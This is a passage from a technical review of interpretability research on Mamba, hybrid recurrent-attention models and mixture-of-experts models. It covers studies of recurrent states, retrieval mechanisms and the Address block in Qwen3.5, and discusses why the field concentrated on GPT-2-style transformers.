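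The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore seems to add little to the differences that training and the autoencoders already produce. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for each match. High correlations were also most common for simple features, such as those that respond to one token.

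Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba features have a strong match in a smaller Pythia model, but their evidence is much weaker than this claim. They measured how much the tokens that activate the two features overlap, and the highest overlap for any feature was only 0.41 out of 1. They set the threshold for a strong match at 0.35 after seeing the scores, and they did not check how high random pairs would score.

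Both comparisons used the residual stream, so they leave open whether the recurrent state holds the same features.

### Reading the recurrent state

The logit lens would be hard to apply to a recurrent state, because the state does not share the residual stream's coordinates. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced for transformers in 2026, measures the connection instead of assuming it. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, extended the lens to the states of Mamba models:

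1. Run 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model.
2. For each layer, calculate how a small change to the state at one token would change the final residual stream at that token and later ones.
3. Average these derivatives over tokens and passages to get a matrix J.
4. On new text, multiply the state s by J and apply the final normalization and the unembedding matrix U:

token scores = U · norm(J s)

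The top tokens are words that the state tends to make more likely in the model's output, now or later. Researchers make a separate matrix for the residual stream in the same way. Both matrices map to the same coordinates, so researchers can add the two readings, and neither matrix requires examples labeled with concepts.

Wang and Reid tested the lens on prompts that involve a known but unstated concept, such as Seattle in "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". In layer 28 of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" fell out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border" and returned to first place at the last token. The pattern didn't hold for a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, where "May" appeared in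 the residual stream but never in the state's top 100.

The table gives Mamba-2's scores on six kinds of task. A concept scores 1 if it ranks first in at least one layer, about 0.5 if its best rank is 10, and 0 if it never reaches the top 100.

| Task | Residual stream, logit lens | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | State, Jacobian lens | Both, Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
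| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state scored higher than the residual stream on every task. The size of some gaps depends on the lens, because the simpler logit lens scored higher than the Jacobian lens on the residual stream in three tasks. For order of operations, the state's lead over the residual stream is 0.335 with the Jacobian lens and 0.148 with the logit lens. Scrambling the order of the state's entries lowered its scores to 0.164 or less, so the readings depend on what the state contains. Across four Mamba models, combining the state and residual readings gave better results than the residual reading alone on at least five of the six tasks.

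The state also kept earlier words readable. Late in an 80-word list, an average of 6.7 earlier words appeared in the state's top five in at least one layer of Mamba-2, compared with 2.1 in the residual stream of a similar-sized Pythia. The lens may detect much less than the state holds. A lens fitted to only 23 of Mamba-2's layers, instead of 63, detected 3.1 words.

### Editing the recurrent state

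Wang and Reid then tested whether changing the concepts they could read would change the model's answers. Let a be the lens direction for the current concept and b the direction for its replacement, both of length 1. They changed the activation x to

x + |x · a| (b − a)

The absolute value ensures that each edit moves toward b even when x · a is negative. The edit was applied at every prompt token in the middle half of the layers.

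The edits worked well when the model only had to name the new concept. In one type of trial, the question asked for a member of a category, and the researchers replaced the model's answer, such as Canada, with another, such as Brazil. Editing Mamba-2's state and residual stream together put the new word in the top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for an earlier method that swaps the two concepts' coordinates. In a separate experiment, editing only the state succeeded in 258 trials, and reversing the edit's direction succeeded in none.

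The results were much weaker when the model had to use the new concept to work out something else. If the edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the answer should become "Isaac", but the models often answered "Newton". Exchanging coordinates produced the requested answer in only 6 or 7 of 90 trials in each Mamba model tested. In Mamba-3, the newer method succeeded in 16 trials when it changed only the state, but in none when it also changed the residual stream.

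Part of the problem is that the models are small. Before any edit, they answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 questions correctly. But another test also suggests that readable concepts in the state may not be essential. Removing up to ten lens directions at each token from the state in the middle half of Mamba-2's layers left all 37 previously correct answers unchanged. The residual stream may have carried enough information by itself, or the model may use other parts of the state.

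### Why retrieval breaks

Mamba is worse than transformers at finding details in long texts. The usual explanation is that its fixed-size state runs out of room. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this with a phone-book task in which the prompt gives the name to look up before the entries. The model then needs to remember only one number, so capacity should not be the problem. Two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still did worse as the phone book grew longer.

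Yarden and colleagues more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books by putting the word "target" before the correct entry. This flag makes the entry easier to recognize but does not increase the state's capacity. They then copied the step sizes for the phone number's ten digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one, which raised accuracy almost to the flagged level. The reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the same step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

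The model appears to fail because its step sizes adjust too late, after some of the layers that should have stored the number have already processed the entry. A layer computes the step size from the current token's vector, so the vector must already indicate that the entry is the requested one. Probes could detect this after one or two layers with the flag. Without it, they needed nearly ten, and the step sizes took several more layers to reflect it. Copying step sizes helped most in the early and middle layers, where many had not yet adjusted.

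The phone-book task is artificial, and the researchers' correction works only because they know where the answer is. They leave open whether the delay comes from the gate's design or from how developers train these models.

Mamba can hold some information for a long time. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of short statements and found that it recalled the first and last ones best. A small number of channels, many of them in layer 17, lose information very slowly. Resetting these channels at the first statement sharply reduced recall of it, while resetting the same number of random channels had little effect.

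### A circuit need not be the only one

Researchers often identify a circuit by finding components that respond to something and showing that the model depends on them. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether this method identifies a unique set of components in Mamba-2. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, and the channels in each head share a step size. In some heads, the step size is unusually large at the start of a document or at a line break.

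They selected 254 heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter model in two ways. Set A contained heads that respond specifically to the start of a document, and set B contained the heads with the highest activations. The sets shared only 13 heads. The table shows how much more the loss rose after silencing each set than after silencing random sets of the same size.

| Silenced heads | First eight tokens | Line breaks |
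|---|---|---|
| All of set A | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| All of set B | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Set A without the shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Set B without the shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

Each set affects line-break prediction even without the 13 shared heads, so neither is the whole circuit. The evidence for this is weaker for the first eight tokens, where set B's effect came almost entirely from the shared heads. The split was different in the smaller model.

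The signal used to find the heads also explained little of their effect. Altering the input-dependent part of the step size changed the loss by at most 0.16, while silencing the same heads' outputs raised it by up to 7.32. This does not contradict the phone book results, because Jiang and Zhang left each head's default step size in place and measured ordinary text prediction, while Yarden and colleagues changed the gates at the exact tokens the model had to retain.

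In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own step size, the selected channels matched the causal effect more closely. But silencing a different set of highly active channels also destroyed the model's ability to retrieve a fact from a long text. Transformers have a similar problem, for example with the backup name movers in GPT-2.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) claims more broadly to have located a weakness. It reports that multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5 improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. But in the main model, the "bottleneck" includes 668 of 768 subspaces, so the gain may be useful but doesn't show that a small part of the model is the cause.

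### How much of the neglect was due to difficulty

Within a year of Mamba's release, researchers had applied patching, fact editing, steering, lenses and sparse autoencoders to it, mostly with modest changes, so the architecture did not prevent them from starting. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran all their experiments on a single graphics card. The convolution and the missing attention weights caused extra work, but researchers soon found ways to handle both.

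The recurrent state is harder to study, partly because of its size. In the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 that Yarden and colleagues used, the state of each layer holds about a million numbers, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. The gates also make the effects of interventions harder to predict, since one change can affect what the layer writes, what it forgets and what it later reads.

Some of the remaining problems also occur in transformers. When Wang and Reid swapped coordinates in the Pythia transformer, they got the requested answer in only 5 of 90 trials, about as few as in the Mamba models. Their lens for the state came out the same year as the transformer version, so the delay in reading states this way is partly due to when the method became available.

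Difficulty therefore explains why researchers know less about what the state does than about what it contains, but not why so few studied these models. Shortages of tools and of large models to study probably contributed. Wang and Reid tested Mamba models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and Yarden and colleagues knew of no large Mamba-3 model. Some larger models combine Mamba layers with attention, which gives information a second route between tokens.

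## Hybrid models that mix attention with recurrent layers

A hybrid model gets information about earlier tokens from two sources. Its softmax-attention layers keep a key and a value for every token and search them directly, while its recurrent layers read from a fixed-size state. Researchers first thought that attention found specific details and that the recurrent layers provided a compressed summary. Experiments in 2026 showed that the recurrent layers also help determine what the attention layers search for.

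### Designs and layer ratios

Softmax attention stores keys and values in a KV cache, which takes up more memory as the text gets longer. Linear attention avoids this by dropping the softmax, which lets a layer add up past keys and values in a matrix of fixed size. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B lists 64 layers in 16 groups, each with three linear-attention layers followed by one softmax-attention layer, so only 16 layers need a growing cache. IBM's card for granite-4.0-h-tiny lists 4 attention layers and 36 Mamba-2 layers.

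*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, reports that a one-to-one ratio of recurrent to attention layers wastes cache memory and a seven-to-one ratio loses recall. Granite's ratio suggests that developers have not settled on a single ratio. *STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies two other models with this general design, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi Linear. Some hybrids, such as Falcon-H1, instead run attention and a recurrent mechanism side by side in each layer.

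### How Gated DeltaNet corrects its memory

The linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5 use Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, introduced. Each head's state is a matrix S that maps keys to values. At token t, the head updates the state and reads from it as follows:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ) kₜᵀ

output = Sₜ qₜ

Here kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the token's key, value and query, αₜ sets how much of the old state the head keeps, and βₜ sets how strongly it writes. The head first multiplies the old state by αₜ. It then reads the value that this scaled state returns for the current key, and adds only the difference between that value and the new one.

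Suppose the state returns 3 for a key of length 1, and a new token pairs the same key with the value 5. Plain linear attention would add the two values, so the key would return 8. Mamba-2 multiplies the state by a decay factor α before adding the full new value, so with α = 0.9 the key would return 2.7 + 5 = 7.7. Gated DeltaNet, with the same α and a write strength β = 1, would also shrink the old value to 2.7 but then add only the difference of 2.3, so the key would return 5. A value of 4 stored under an orthogonal key would only shrink to 3.6.

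Overlapping keys still interfere with each other, and a head with 128-dimensional keys, as in Qwen3.5-27B, can keep at most 128 keys fully separate. In tests by Yang and colleagues on models with 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet found a number hidden in about 4,000 tokens of text 92% of the time, compared with 56% for Mamba-2. At 8,000 tokens, the figures fell to 30% and 17%. Hybrid models keep some softmax attention mainly to make up for this weak recall.

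### The earlier view of attention's role

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced retrieval to two kinds of attention head. In a multiple-choice question, a gather head condenses each option into the line break that ends it. An aggregate head in a later layer then attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries and picks out the right one. In a pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, disabling one head of either kind cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 66% to about 25%, which is chance.

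Mamba models contain gather and aggregate heads too, but the heads' weights spread to neighboring tokens, so the models need more heads to perform the same function. Hybrid models use attention for the aggregation. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B from bringing information to the last token, MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%.

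In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) found that removing attention from the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba reduced retrieval to 0%, and they concluded that retrieval depends "exclusively on self-attention layers". Developers can also use this dependence when designing hybrids. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) converted a transformer into a hybrid that kept only 2% of its attention heads and recovered over 95% of the transformer's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to choose which heads should keep softmax attention.

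These results show that hybrids need attention for lookups. But an attention head can find the right entry only if its query already contains what to look for, and most of the layers that help compute that query in a hybrid are recurrent.

### A dictionary lookup

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) examines how hybrids prepare the query. Each prompt contains a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and the model must give the value of one key. The prompt ends with the beginning of the answer, so the model only has to predict the value as the next token. The paper mainly studies Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers, numbered from zero.

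To find where the lookup happens, they cut off the model after each layer in turn and read out a prediction. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a softmax-attention layer, which they call the reader. They then intervened on each block, meaning an unbroken run of linear-attention layers, in two ways:

- Removal sets the outputs of the block's linear-attention layers to zero at every position, leaving the feed-forward layers in place.
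- Transplantation is activation patching of the block's output at the last position, from one prompt (the donor) into another (the host) with the same dictionary but a different question. If the output determines what the model retrieves, the model should answer the donor's question.

Two blocks stood out, which Zeng and colleagues named Encode and Address. The Address block comes just before the reader.

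| Qwen3.5-9B | Encode (layers 0–2) | Address (layers 16–18) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removal | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Reader's attention to the right entry after removal (0.83 before) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Answers redirected by transplantation | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With two other wordings of the prompt, transplanting the Address block redirected 0.97 and 0.98 of the answers. No other single block redirected any.

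The Address block mainly shapes the reader's query. When Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with the query from a run without the block, the reader picked the right entry only about half the time. When they kept the original query and took only the keys from that run, it always picked the right entry.

The block gets the target from its recurrent state. Replacing the host's state with the donor's just before the last token redirected 99% of the answers, even though the model then processed the host's last token. Replacing the host's input to the block at the last position with the donor's input, while keeping the host's state, redirected none.

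Replacing the Encode block with a linear map applied to each token separately did not reduce accuracy on this task, although it raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 44.7. For this task, the block therefore seems to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use, without needing to combine tokens.

### Why removal alone would have missed the Address block

Qwen3.5-9B still answered every question in the main format correctly after the Address block was removed, but this accuracy hides the block's role. Two later softmax-attention layers, 23 and 27, made up for the reader that failed, using a weaker signal about the queried key from the linear-attention blocks after the Address block. When the Address block is present, all three readers use its stronger signal, so a transplant changes the answer. Backup name movers in GPT-2 small similarly hid the role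 of the main ones.

Removing the block still cut the correct value's logit lead over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6, and the reader stopped attending to the right entry. These effects show that the reader depends on the block, but not that the block determines which entry the reader selects. In Granite 4.0-1B, which has no such backup, removing either the Encode or the Address block reduced accuracy to 0.00, so removal did not distinguish their roles. Transplantation did, because it redirected every answer for the Address block and none for the Encode block.

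Removing a component can also damage the whole model. Switching off the Encode block's linear attention raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so the effect on retrieval is probably part of a wider breakdown. Transplanting an activation is less disruptive because the same model produced it on a nearly identical prompt.

### Moving a block from Qwen to Granite

Zeng and colleagues next replaced the Address block of one model with that of another. Qwen and Granite represent text differently, so the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between their representations, without changing either model's weights. The table shows the receiving model's accuracy, with the donor block's recurrent layers switched off in the middle column.

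| Donor → receiver | Block removed | Donor block without recurrence | Full donor block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite 4.0-1B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite 4.0-7B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The middle column matters because a flexible enough translation could solve part of the task by itself. Its low scores show that most of the performance comes from the donor's recurrent computation. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 can therefore each prepare a query that the other family's attention can use, though they may compute it differently.

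The last transfer worked poorly, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.75 for the intact Qwen3.5-9B. For both scores, the researchers cut the model off after layer 19 so that later layers could not compensate. Granite 4.0-7B splits the work between two Address blocks with a softmax-attention layer between them, but the experiment ran the blocks consecutively, without that layer.

### More blocks in larger models

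Among six Qwen3.5 models, the four smallest have one Address block each, and the two largest have several.

| Qwen3.5 model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

In the models up to 9B, the first reader passes information to later ones, so one block can guide them all. In the two largest models, separate blocks guide different readers, and no single block can redirect the answer. Researchers can see what the five Address blocks in the 27B model do only by transplanting them together, because transplanting one block at a time would identify none of them and removing all five would not reduce accuracy.

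Removing the 35B-A3B model's Address blocks cut accuracy to 0.34, which doesn't fit a simple trend toward more backup. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, these interventions may also have changed which experts ran in later layers. Zeng and colleagues leave the comparison with dense models to future work.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence that the Address block controls these lookups is strong, but it comes from one synthetic task in two families of open models. Every key and value is a single token, and the dictionary has only eight entries. Ordinary questions often describe what they are looking for without naming it, but in this task the queried key appears in the prefilled answer, just before the last token, so the state has to carry it only a short distance.

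The analysis is also coarse. The experiments show what the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B does as a whole, but not what each of its three layers contributes or which of their heads matter. Transplanting any one of these layers redirected no answers, whereas transplanting one layer of nine in Granite 4.0-1B redirected 93% of answers.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, provide independent support from a task in which the model has to work out the key. In one example, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The model must first arrive at "Alice", which the question doesn't mention.

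They copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another, choosing stories for which three explanations predict different answers. In the donor story, line 14 places Alice in the office. In the receiving story, Alice is in the garden, and line 14 places Bob in the kitchen. The model would favor "office" if the copied residual stream carries the answer itself, "garden" if it carries a key used to look up the answer, and "kitchen" if it carries the position of the line.

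In the hybrid Nemotron-H, the copied vector mostly favored the key's answer until the last attention layer and the donor's own answer after it. On one version of the task, 95% of this change came from attention layers, which are only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. Swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers in four hybrids shifted part of the lookup to a different person, which supports the view that recurrent layers carry the key to attention. Which recurrent layers do this is less clear, because swapping supposedly unimportant ones in Nemotron-H created almost as much of the new lookup. However, swapping those layers left the original lookup nearly intact, while swapping the selected layers did not.

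Kale and colleagues also found that recurrent layers do limited retrieval without attention in some hybrids. They replaced the states of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location, relative to her old one, by 1.3 to 2.7. The top answer usually stayed the same because attention had already made the original location much more likely. RecurrentGemma-9B showed no such effect, which agrees with what Michalak and Abreu found in that model. Its recurrent state is a vector rather than a matrix, so it stores no key-value pairs for a query to match.

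### What else the recurrent state carries

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested the two kinds of memory in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B separately. They let each model read some context, kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving items from dictionaries and lists when they had only the cache, but retrieved no items when they had only the state.

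The pattern reversed for instructions about which language to use. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy with only the state, and almost none with only the cache. When told to answer in French, a model with only the cache could name the requested language but still answered other questions in English.

Erasing one memory while keeping the other puts the model in an unnatural situation, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language requested by the second. A researcher who examines only attention could therefore miss why a hybrid follows an instruction.

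The failure to retrieve anything from the state is compatible with the Address block's role because the two experiments removed different things. Afendulev and colleagues erased only what the context had left in the state. The recurrent layers then processed the question normally, so they could still prepare a query for attention to use on the stored dictionary.

The short convolution before each recurrent update, which Mamba layers also have, is a further complication. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased the convolution's stored inputs in Qwen3.5-9B, let the model read four tokens, and then used values from an undisturbed run to restore either those inputs or the recurrent state. Four tokens later, the model's predictions were about ten times further from normal when only the convolution had been restored than when only the state had been. The disturbance had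 spread to the state and persisted there, so patching the convolution for a few tokens can have effects long after the patch ends.

Cai and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the states of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from those of a 4-billion-parameter one. In an exploratory comparison, an adjustment that cut the reconstruction error by 72% made the larger model's predictions slightly worse. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on recurrent states should therefore test how the reconstructed states affect the model's output, since a low reconstruction error may not mean the important information survived.

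## Why these parts were neglected

Papers seldom explain why their authors chose one model or component over another, and no one seems to have surveyed interpretability researchers about it. The evidence about causes is therefore indirect. It comes from what the methods assume, when tools and models became available, and what happened when someone did study a neglected part. At least eight explanations are plausible, but none fits all seven cases.

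### Methods that depend on adding things up

The residual stream is a sum, so the standard tools work best on components that add their own terms to it, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers. Normalization, the attention softmax, expert routing and rotary encodings change how much the other terms count, and a recurrent state holds information outside the stream. Researchers have often acknowledged setting such parts aside, for example when they left normalization out of their equations or held attention patterns fixed.

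This explanation covers more cases than any other, but it doesn't explain the neglect of token embeddings or of what experts represent in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. The embedding is the first term in the sum, and an MoE layer's output splits exactly into contributions from each expert, so the usual accounting could have included both.

### Tools built for GPT-2

TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda created in 2022, lets researchers record and edit a model's activations. Its project page still describes it as a library for "GPT-2 Style language models" and links to tutorials in which newcomers code GPT-2 from scratch and replicate the indirect-object circuit.

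Before 2026, supporting a new architecture meant rewriting it to fit the library's single transformer implementation. Meyer, in *TransformerLens 2.0*, reported in spring 2024 that missing models were one of users' most common complaints. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, concedes that support for new models "lagged behind the field". The delays varied a lot:

| Model | Open weights | TransformerLens support |
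|---|---|---|
| Mixtral (MoE) | December 2023 | about April 2024 |
| OLMoE (MoE) | September 2024 | early 2026 |
| Mamba (state-space) | December 2023 | April 2026, preliminary |

TransformerLens 3.0 wraps the model code that Hugging Face already maintains instead of rewriting it, and it supported 48 architectures at launch. Larson calls its support for Mamba and hybrid models "rough, proof-of-concept implementations". In the summer of 2026, the maintainers used Claude to help write more than 30 further adapters, as the change log shows. These cover several MoE models, Falcon Mamba, and the hybrids Bamba and OLMo Hybrid. The maintainers tested many of them only on tiny stand-in models, some with random weights, and left testing on the full-size models for later.

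The library's general benchmark suite still excludes state-space models because of what the project page calls "transformer-shaped assumptions". The maintainers plan to revisit this if hybrids become a priority or a user asks, which suggests demand has been low.

Missing tools probably slowed work on MoE and hybrid models, but they didn't prevent it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso published their Mamba circuit two years before TransformerLens supported the architecture. Missing tools also can't explain the neglect of normalization, embeddings or attention patterns, since GPT-2 has all three. But TransformerLens may have made normalization easier to overlook, because until version 3.0 it folded the learned normalization weights into neighboring matrices by default when it loaded a model.

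### Small models and computing costs

An MoE model has to keep all its experts in memory even though only a few run on each token. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, which take up 94 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than most single graphics cards hold. OLMoE needs about 14 gigabytes. Many academic groups could begin practical work on MoE models only when OLMoE was released in late 2024. But the main studies of what OLMoE's experts represent, by Herbst and colleagues and by Lasy and colleagues, date from 2026, so the late arrival of small models explains only part of the delay.

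Late availability explains more about the neglect of hybrids. Google released the small hybrid RecurrentGemma in 2024, but designs like those in current use came later. Hugging Face's release notes, *New model additions*, describe Qwen3-Next, which combines Gated DeltaNet, softmax attention and MoE layers. Hugging Face's library began to support it around October 2025. Small models that combine all these features are newer still. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists one from November 2026 with 6.8 billion parameters, 29 Mamba-3 layers, 7 attention layers and experts in every layer.

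Mamba is the clearest counterexample. Its developers released models as small as 130 million parameters along with the architecture, but most researchers still didn't study them.

Researchers may also stay with familiar models because feature dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, take a lot of compute to train. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours. A team that has trained one set has good reason to keep using the same model. Herbst and colleagues present whole experts as a more scalable unit of analysis, partly because feature dictionaries take so much compute.

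However, training dictionaries takes a lot of compute for dense models too, and one dictionary trained on an MoE layer's output covers all of its experts. Several neglected parts also took little compute to study. Heimersheim removed normalization from GPT-2 small using about 590 million tokens of text, and the search for glitch tokens starts from the weights alone. Of the seven cases, compute matters most for attention patterns, because splitting attention scores into pairs of features requires dictionaries throughout the model.

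### Shared tasks, incentives and closed weights

A shared task makes results comparable, but it also influences which parts look important. Indirect object identification requires moving a name from one position to another, so it highlights attention heads. It also gives researchers a known answer to check new methods against, which few tasks do. Barez and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted benchmarks and that different methods serve different goals. For example, developers of sparse autoencoders measure reconstruction and sparsity, while researchers who search for circuits measure faithfulness or coverage.

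This better explains why researchers keep using GPT-2 small than why they neglect other architectures, because the task is easy to adapt. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, for example, ran a version of it on Mamba.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, blame part of the field's limited practical impact on its incentives. Researchers can get a paper on a new method accepted without showing that the method is useful, while reviewers may dismiss applications as "merely engineering". Orgad and colleagues also criticize simplified setups, especially small models and tasks that need only one predicted token, and say that many papers don't test whether results hold across architectures. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

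That figure measures practical usefulness, so it is little evidence of which components researchers study. The incentives could also either discourage or encourage work on new architectures. Applying a known method to Mamba may look like engineering, but the first study of a new architecture is itself novel. Careful comparisons across several architectures are more likely to be neglected, because they take extra work and seldom produce a new method.

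Closed weights are a weaker explanation. Most interpretability methods need access to weights and activations, so outsiders can't apply them to proprietary models, but anyone can download Mixtral, OLMoE or Mamba. Anthropic's researchers had full access to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their attribution graphs still left out how attention patterns form.

A simpler reason is that the field is small. On the TransformerLens project page, Nanda's standard answer to why no one has tried something is that "there aren't enough people". He also tells newcomers that they can solve important problems with a small model in a free online notebook. This is good advice for beginners, but if many of them follow it, they will produce many studies of small dense transformers.

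### The case for concentrating on a few models

Concentrating on a few networks also has advantages. Sharkey and colleagues compare well-studied networks to the model organisms of biology, such as fruit flies and mice. Biologists who want to image a certain type of neural activity in mice already have hypotheses about which proteins to label, because others have studied mice for decades. Studying the same animal also lets them check new results against old ones.

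Interpretability has benefited in the same way. Because Wang and colleagues had already identified three name movers, Zhang and Nanda could show that one form of patching finds only one of them. Researchers were able to correct earlier accounts of how small networks learn group operations because they were studying the same networks. Findings from small transformers have also influenced other architectures. According to Orgad and colleagues, induction heads helped inspire Mamba's selective updates, because they provided a mechanism for learning from the prompt that earlier state-space models lacked.

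David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, defends curiosity-driven research more broadly, arguing that no one can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and ask only that the field also track practical value.

But the field's choice of GPT-2 as a standard model to study is questionable by Sharkey and colleagues' own criteria. They want a model that is open and cheap to run, has public training data and several versions trained from different random seeds, and represents a broad range of systems. GPT-2 is cheap to run and its weights are public, but OpenAI never released its training data. It doesn't represent even dense models very well, since most current open ones encode position and normalize activations differently. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that studying toy models or narrow subtasks may favor methods that fail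 in realistic settings.

The defense depends on findings carrying over from one network to others. Biologists have an independent reason to expect findings to carry over between species, because flies, mice and humans share ancestors. The closest equivalent for neural networks is the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks learn similar features and circuits. Many researchers seem to rely on something like it when they choose what to study. Sawant and Krejčí's review, for example, prioritized transformers and included related architectures only "when methodologically relevant". Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers who study almost only transformers can't tell which of their findings are general.

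### What carried over and what did not

The evidence so far suggests that features and broad algorithms carry over better than the details of where and how a model implements them.

Mamba shares most of its features and its induction procedure with a comparable transformer, but it writes the key information one token later. The models that Busigin and Pinter tested all assemble words in the same way, but at different depths. An algorithm found in GPT-2 would therefore often hold in other models, but often at different layers or token positions.

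Fewer studies have directly compared MoE models with dense ones. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), which compares how the two store knowledge, notes that most work on internal mechanisms examines dense models after training. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) says it is unclear whether findings about dense models apply to MoE models. It compares a five-layer MoE model with a similar dense one using a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and finds that the MoE model learned fewer but more specific features. This is only one small pair of models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a dense model's feature dictionary describes an MoE model of similar ability.

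Methods also have a mixed record of transferring to other architectures. Several worked on Mamba with modest changes, but removing components would have hidden the role of a key recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B, and attribution patching misses the effects of switching between experts. A method can therefore appear to transfer while giving wrong answers. This is a stronger argument against relying on a few dense models than any difference in features.

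### Separating difficulty from habit

If existing methods mostly worked when researchers first applied them to a neglected part, difficulty can't have been the main reason for the delay. By this test, researchers neglected Mamba mostly out of habit, which a lack of tools reinforced. The exception is Mamba's recurrent state, which needed new methods.

Expert routing is a different case, because researchers did apply the standard gradient methods to MoE models, and the methods failed for a reason that more careful use can't fix. On questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, Xu and colleagues found that replacing simple attribution patching with a five-step second-order method reduced the average error in Qwen3.6 only from 0.068 to 0.063 logits. Lu and colleagues held experts fixed in the patched layer, which avoids part of the problem but changes what is being measured.

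Routing also complicates the routine work of preparing a model for analysis. A rounding error that is harmless in a dense model can make an MoE router pick a different expert. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that Mixtral's logits at 16-bit precision deviated from the original model's, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. It advises users to raise the precision or skip the usual preprocessing of the weights, which includes the folding that makes GPT-2 convenient to study.

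The table gives a judgment for each case. "Tractability" means how far researchers have got with the methods they have tried, and that progress may change quickly for the newest architectures.

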